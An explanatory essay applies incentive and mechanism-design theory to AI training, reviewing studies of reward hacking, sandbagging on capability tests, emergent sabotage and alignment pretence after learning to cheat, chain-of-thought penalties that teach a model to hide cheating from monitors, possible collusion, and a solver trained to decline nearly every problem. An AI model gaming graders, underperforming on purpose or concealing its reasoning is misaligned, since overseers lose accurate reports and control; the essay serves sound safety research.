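Detail can also make distortion less worthwhile. The largest American banks must hold extra capital according to how much damage their failure could do, and some of the figures behind this surcharge come from a single day at the end of the year. A bank can shrink its positions for that day and rebuild them in January. The 2026 proposal would use the average of daily or monthly figures instead, so a bank would have to stay smaller all year to get the same benefit. It would also set the surcharge in steps of 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.5, which reduces the reward for getting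 just under a threshold. Frankel and Kartik's flatter rules similarly make each unit of distortion worth less.

A second measure is most useful when it comes from somebody else or would be costly to falsify. German banks understated risk less for the few firms that had a rating from an outside agency, perhaps because supervisors could compare the bank's estimate with the agency's rating. Interest rates could be another check, since a bank that lowers them to make a loan look safe gives up income. German supervisors did not see the rates on individual loans. If they started to use them, some banks would probably charge fees instead, so supervisors would need to count fees as well.

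Comparing a bank's average estimated default rate with its actual rate can miss misreporting that lowers its capital requirement. Required capital rises fastest with risk among the safest loans, so a bank could understate the risk of those loans, overstate the risk of its riskiest ones, and still get the average right while holding less capital. To catch this, supervisors would have to compare the rates separately for each risk group, and each group would have fewer defaults to learn from.

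For heart patients, a score based on test results could help the regional boards decide which exceptions to examine before a transplant. But the tests would need to predict death well for unusual patients, because exceptions exist for them.

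## Do these tools work on trained AI systems?

Economists designed auctions, contracts and audits for people who want something. Banks, for example, understate risk because it saves them money, and a doctor may choose a balloon pump partly because it moves a patient up the waiting list for a heart transplant. A language model's "reward" is a number that a training program uses to adjust the model, so it matters whether the model wants that reward.

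### What an incentive is for a model

Some evidence suggests that a model pursues a payoff much as a contractor does. Experiments in *why do models task game* tested DeepSeek v4 Pro, which sometimes games its tasks. Whether it did so depended on what it believed about oversight, the grader's capability, and whether it would get points for partial success, whereas a crude habit of taking shortcuts would not respond to such beliefs.

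But promising a model a reward may not improve its performance. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, ran 240 trials with two models on 60 personal-assistant tasks. Adding incentives to the prompt had no detectable effect on the models' success rate (p = 0.62). Giving them more resources raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. The two studies are compatible because a model that already does its best has no extra effort to give for a bonus, though it may still look for an easier way to pass.

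*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses "incentive" for any training signal that makes a behaviour more likely. A model can respond to an incentive in this sense without knowing that the reward exists, so ChatGPT could pick up its goblin habit without knowing that goblins scored well. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common.

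A third view treats a model's preferences as shorthand for coherent behaviour, as economists often do with people. If someone's choices are consistent enough, an economist can describe those choices as if the person were maximising something, whatever is going on in their head.

In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) argue that a designer doesn't have to settle this question, just as an auctioneer can raise revenue without understanding how the brain makes choices. They accept that nobody fully knows what preferences training produces, so they treat a model's preferences as private information. Their mathematics is the same whether those preferences are real or only a summary of what the model does.

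They also describe two ways a model might come to behave better in tests than in use. The model might infer that its test results affect what happens to it later. Or training might remove only the misbehaviour that developers detect. This could leave models that misbehave only when nobody is checking, even if no model ever planned to deceive anyone.

Yet training can also give a model habits that go far beyond what the reward encouraged. Hubinger (2025) and colleagues at Anthropic and Redwood Research taught a model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it in coding environments that Anthropic uses. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious people, pretend to share its developers' aims and attempt sabotage, including of the study's own code. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting,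 it still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour went away.

The rewards for cheating were the same in both cases, so they can't explain the difference. A theory of incentives would predict the cheating but not the sabotage. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that raises a similar concern, that a model which cheats when little is at stake may cause bigger problems when the stakes are higher.

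### Abilities that a model can hide but not fake

In Bergemann and colleagues' framework, the designer doesn't know what a model wants, what it can do or how much it knows about the situation. But she has one advantage that a city hiring contractors often lacks, because a model can't fake an ability, such as breaking into a secure computer, on a test that requires it. A model can still hide an ability it has by deliberately doing badly on the test, which is called sandbagging. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which models did this after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions or to training that removed the ability.

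The model first makes a report. The designer then recommends what the model should do in each situation it might face and attaches a reward to every action. The designer can ban an action by giving it an infinitely large penalty. Finally, the model learns which situation it is in and acts. The report can be any behaviour that developers consider before giving a model more freedom, such as a test score, an interview, a request for approval or its record during a trial period.

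The revelation principle holds in this framework because a false claim is either free or impossible for the model to make. The designer can therefore ask the model directly about its abilities and preferences, as long as she makes it worthwhile for the model to answer honestly and follow her recommendation. The principle failed for the road firms that paid to raise their inspection scores, because lying cost them money.

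The proof again uses a clerk who plays the original game on the model's behalf. A strong model can do anything in a test that a weak one can, so it could have imitated the weak model in the original game. If imitation wasn't worthwhile in that game, lying to the clerk isn't worthwhile either. The designer also has to deter a model from lying and then disobeying. For example, a model might pretend to be harmless to get wide permissions, then use them for something its hidden abilities make possible.

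Even when a model's abilities and preferences are known, rewards may not be able to steer it. Suppose a coding model can tell whether a flaw is minor or serious, but the developer sees only which repair the model makes. She wants a quick patch for minor flaws and a thorough repair for serious ones.

- If the model prefers the quick patch by 5 points for minor flaws and by 2 for serious ones, a bonus of 3 points for thorough repairs produces the right choice in both cases.
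- If it prefers the quick patch by 2 points for minor flaws and by 5 for serious ones, no bonus works. A bonus of 3 produces the wrong choice in both cases, and a bonus of 6 makes the model do a thorough repair every time.

Bergemann and colleagues' general condition is a version of this comparison. The developer's plan assigns an action to each situation. For any loop of situations, the developer adds up what the model would gain by taking, in each situation, the action meant for the next one. Rewards can support the plan only if no loop has a positive total. In the second case above, if the model swaps the two repairs, it gains 5 points on serious flaws and loses 2 on minor ones. The total is 3, so rewards can't support that plan.

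The problem disappears if the developer can check how serious each flaw was, because she can then reward thorough repairs only when the flaw was serious. As in an incomplete contract, she can't make the reward depend on seriousness if she can't observe it.

### When it helps to test a model's abilities

Suppose a city lets an AI agent order gravel. The right order is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 tonnes, and only the agent knows it. The city wants to keep the average squared error low, but it can only set an upper limit on orders. If the agent always wants 40 tonnes more than the right amount, the best limit is 60 tonnes. The limit then applies whenever the right amount is between 20 and 100 tonnes, and the average of that range is 60.

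The agent is equally likely to be weak or strong. A weak agent can't manage an order above 80 tonnes, while a strong one can manage any order. The city can test the agent's strength, but a strong agent can fail on purpose. The table shows the average squared error when only one of the two kinds wants too much gravel.

| Which kind wants too much | One limit of 72 tonnes | Different limits based on the test | If the city knew which kind it had |
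|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 436 | 373 | 373 |
| Strong | 436 | 453 | 387 |

When the weak agent is the biased one, the city sets a limit of 60 tonnes for agents that fail the test and 100 for those that pass. A strong agent has no reason to fail on purpose, since it would get a tighter limit. A weak agent would like the looser limit but can't pass. The city therefore does as well as if it had known which kind of agent it had.

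When the strong agent is the biased one, the city would like to limit strong agents to 60 tonnes and let weak ones order up to 80. But a strong agent would then deliberately fail the test to get the higher limit, and the city would do worse than with a single limit. To prevent this, the city must make the limit for passing at least as high as the limit for failing. Its best option is to ignore the test and set one limit of about 72 tonnes.

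Bergemann and colleagues proved a general version of this for upper limits. Testing is as good as knowing the truth if bias falls as ability rises, but useless if bias rises with ability. If models of moderate ability are the most biased, the designer should give many of them the same limit and relax it only for models that prove they are highly capable.

Nobody knows which of these cases describes current models, and the answer matters for company policy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have policies that require more safeguards before they release a model with more dangerous abilities, so a model that scores low on tests of those abilities can be released with fewer safeguards. This is reasonable if models don't manipulate their scores, but a capable and badly aligned model would have a reason to score low on purpose. Developers can reduce the risk by making abilities harder to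 hide. Bergemann and colleagues mention one technique, adding a little random noise to a model's internal settings, that can reveal hidden abilities.

Better knowledge of a model's preferences also helps. In the gravel example, the best single limit is 100 tonnes minus the square root of the average squared bias. That average is the square of the mean bias plus its variance, so the city can raise the limit if training makes agents less biased or if research reduces uncertainty about how biased they are. Bergemann and colleagues found that each kind of progress is worth more when the other has already been made.

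### A model that answers and a model that checks

Rewards for AI systems avoid some of the financial problems that limited earlier designs. Under those designs, VCG payments might leave a city $140,000 short, and a small contractor might go bankrupt before it could pay a large fine. Bergemann and colleagues point out that developers can make a model's reward larger without spending more money, and that nothing limits its size. In theory, if several models hold different beliefs about one another, a designer can use such rewards to achieve any outcome she likes, by scoring the models' reports about each other. But honest reporting would be only one of the possible equilibria, and the framework doesn't yet rule out collusion between the models.

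Larger penalties can also have a surprising effect on the checker. Agarwal and colleagues study a game between a solver, which gives answers, and an auditor, which decides whether to have them checked. The solver receives r_A if its answer passes a check or goes unchecked, and r_M if a check finds the answer bad. It also gains Ω from a bad answer, perhaps because other parts of its training favour answers that merely sound persuasive. The auditor receives r_catch for finding a bad answer, loses r_audit for every check, and also loses r_fp if it challenges a good answer.

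In equilibrium, the share of good answers h and the share of answers checked q are

h = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp) and q = Ω / (r_A − r_M).

Suppose the solver earns 1 point for a good answer and loses 1 for a bad answer that the auditor catches, and Ω is 0.5. The solver gains 0.5 from a bad answer and loses 2 if the auditor checks it, so it is indifferent between good and bad answers when the auditor checks 25% of them. The solver would always give bad answers if the auditor checked less often, and never if it checked more often.

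Suppose the auditor earns 1 point for a catch, loses 0.1 for each check and loses another 0.2 for a false alarm. When 75% of answers are good, the auditor is indifferent between checking and not checking, because a check earns an average of 0.25 points from catches and loses the same amount from the check itself and false alarms. The table shows what happens in equilibrium if the designer changes one reward at a time.

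| Rewards | Good answers | Answers checked | Bad answers that nobody catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 75% | 25% | 19% |
| Penalty for a bad answer rises from 1 to 4 | 75% | 10% | 23% |
| Reward for a catch rises from 1 to 2 | 86% | 25% | 10% |

The larger penalty makes the solver easier to deter, so the auditor checks less. The solver is no more honest than before, and more bad answers get through. To improve the answers, the designer has to increase the auditor's reward for catches or make checking easier. George Tsebelis made a similar argument about crime and policing in 1990. The result depends on the auditor choosing how often to check. If the designer fixed that rate at 25%, a larger penalty would deter every bad answer.

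Models in training may never settle at this equilibrium. If the solver improves, the auditor learns to check less, and the solver then learns to give bad answers again. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, explains that treating other agents as a fixed part of the environment fails when they are all learning at once, and that some theorems rule out a general guarantee that separate learners will reach an equilibrium. The formulas therefore predict the direction of an effect more reliably than its size.

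Agarwal and colleagues responded by changing the rewards during training. They used a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, as both solver and auditor. The solver either wrote a program or declined. The auditor either accepted the program or wrote one test that it predicted the program would fail. After each round of training, a controller estimated how good the results were and picked one of eight sets of rewards for the next round, favouring those that had worked well but still trying the others. In that estimate, a correct program counted as 1, a wrong one that the auditor caught as 0.5, declining as 0.1, a false alarm as −0.3 and a wrong program that nobody caught as −1.

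Before training, the solver gave wrong programs for 61.9% of the problems set aside for testing. Training with changing rewards reduced this to 28.6%. The best of the three main alternatives, which trained both models with one fixed set of rewards, ended at 59.8%. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, the new method's rate was 56.75%, compared with 84% for a method that rewarded only whether the program was right.

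These figures count wrong programs as a share of all problems, so the solver can also lower them by declining more often. On LiveCodeBench it declined much more often, solved fewer problems in total than the method with the simple reward, and scored worse than the untrained model on the researchers' own scale. But the programs it did write were more likely to be right than those from any other method compared.

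The researchers ran each method only once, so luck may account for some of the gap. The controller's final estimates placed the fixed set of rewards that ended at 59.8% among the best of the eight, yet that set did little when used throughout. This suggests that switching between rewards helped, but confirming it would take more runs. Programming is also an unusually easy case because a computer can check whether code works by running it.

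### Scoring a model that can say it doesn't know

Declining to answer is often the right thing to do, and a simple change in scoring can encourage it. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses k points and declining earns nothing. If a model has a probability p of being right, it expects p − k(1 − p) from answering. Answering is therefore worthwhile only if

p > k / (1 + k).

The threshold is 50% if a wrong answer loses 1 point, 75% if it loses 3 and 90% if it loses 9. If there is no penalty for wrong answers, the model should always guess.

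Suppose a model is certain of 60 answers out of 100 and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it always answers, it gets 70 right and 30 wrong on average, so it scores 70 if wrong answers carry no penalty and 40 if each one loses a point. If it instead says "I don't know" when it isn't certain, it scores 60 in both cases.

Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this helps to explain why models confidently state falsehoods. Most of the leading benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guessed would score better than one that didn't. They proposed adding penalties for wrong answers to these benchmarks and stating in the instructions how confident a model should be before it answers. A benchmark doesn't train a model by itself, so the change would work partly by giving companies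 that want to top the rankings a reason to train their models to guess less.

Developers can also put the scoring into training. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Mehul Damani and colleagues had models give a confidence p with every answer. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. If an answer has a true probability q of being right, the expected reward is

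q² − (p − q)².

The model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true confidence. The Brier penalty alone would not be enough, because a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer and stating 0% confidence. Training with the combined reward made the models' stated confidence more accurate without making their answers worse. Training only on whether answers were right made their stated confidence less accurate.

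Rewarding a model for declining is riskier. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a solver without an auditor and gave it a positive reward for declining, it learned to decline almost every problem. If declining earns *a* points, the threshold for answering rises to (*a* + *k*)/(1 + *k*), which is 55% when *a* is 0.1 and *k* is 1. A model that is right about 40% of the time and can't tell which problems are easy would score highest by never answering. The same reward might work well for a model that is better at judging its chances of being right.

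### Penalising what a model writes about its reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to look for signs of cheating. Penalising a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut can make this check less reliable. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, that put this kind of pressure on the written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main results. Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheats that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

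If the signs of cheating are a fair guide to its amount, there were 126 cases of cheating at the end of training for every 100 at the start. The cases that the model mentioned in its reasoning fell only from about 89 to 80, while those it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. Anyone who judged the training by the model's reasoning would have thought that it had gone well.

In a similar run without this pressure, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the pressure made the model stop mentioning cheating, but weaker evidence that it caused more cheating, because a model may learn more shortcuts during training anyway.

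The road contractor would do the same if the city fined it for every cold patch in its work log. It would lay as many cold patches as before but log fewer of them, and the city would lose its best source of information about them. Developers can still act on what they read by fixing the faulty task or grader, which removes the gain from cheating without giving the model a particular reason to hide it.

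Leaving the reasoning alone doesn't guarantee that it is honest. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than any current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because no test for such control existed yet.

### Training that carries over to new situations

A designer who rewards good behaviour in a few tests hopes it will carry over to everything else. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Jon Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether it does, using older Claude models. They first trained a model on cases much like those in a test of how AI systems behave in fictional dilemmas. The model's score on that test improved, but it did no better in separate audits of its behaviour. Most of the theory of gaming would predict this, since the training rewarded good behaviour only in situations that resembled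 the test.

The researchers had more success with training that looked less relevant. When they trained a model to give people good advice about ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero. It also helped to train models on stories about AI systems that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

These results are hard to explain if a reward is only a payoff. A model rewarded for giving good advice gains nothing by behaving well when it faces a dilemma of its own. Wang and Huang's distortion index, which predicts neglect of whatever the evaluation leaves out, also gives no reason to expect improvement there. The training seems more likely to have changed something general about how the model acts. In Hubinger and colleagues' study, rewarding cheating similarly led to sabotage. Designers of AI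 rewards therefore have to consider what else a rewarded behaviour might teach the model, which is seldom a concern when a city pays for pothole repairs.

Good behaviour may not spread as reliably as these experiments suggest. Bergemann and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which researchers planted a bad behaviour in models. Training meant to remove the behaviour could instead make a model better at recognising when to hide it. Developers therefore need some tests that are unlike the training cases and are kept out of later training. Otherwise a model could learn to pass those tests too without behaving any better elsewhere, as Kutasov and colleagues' first model did.
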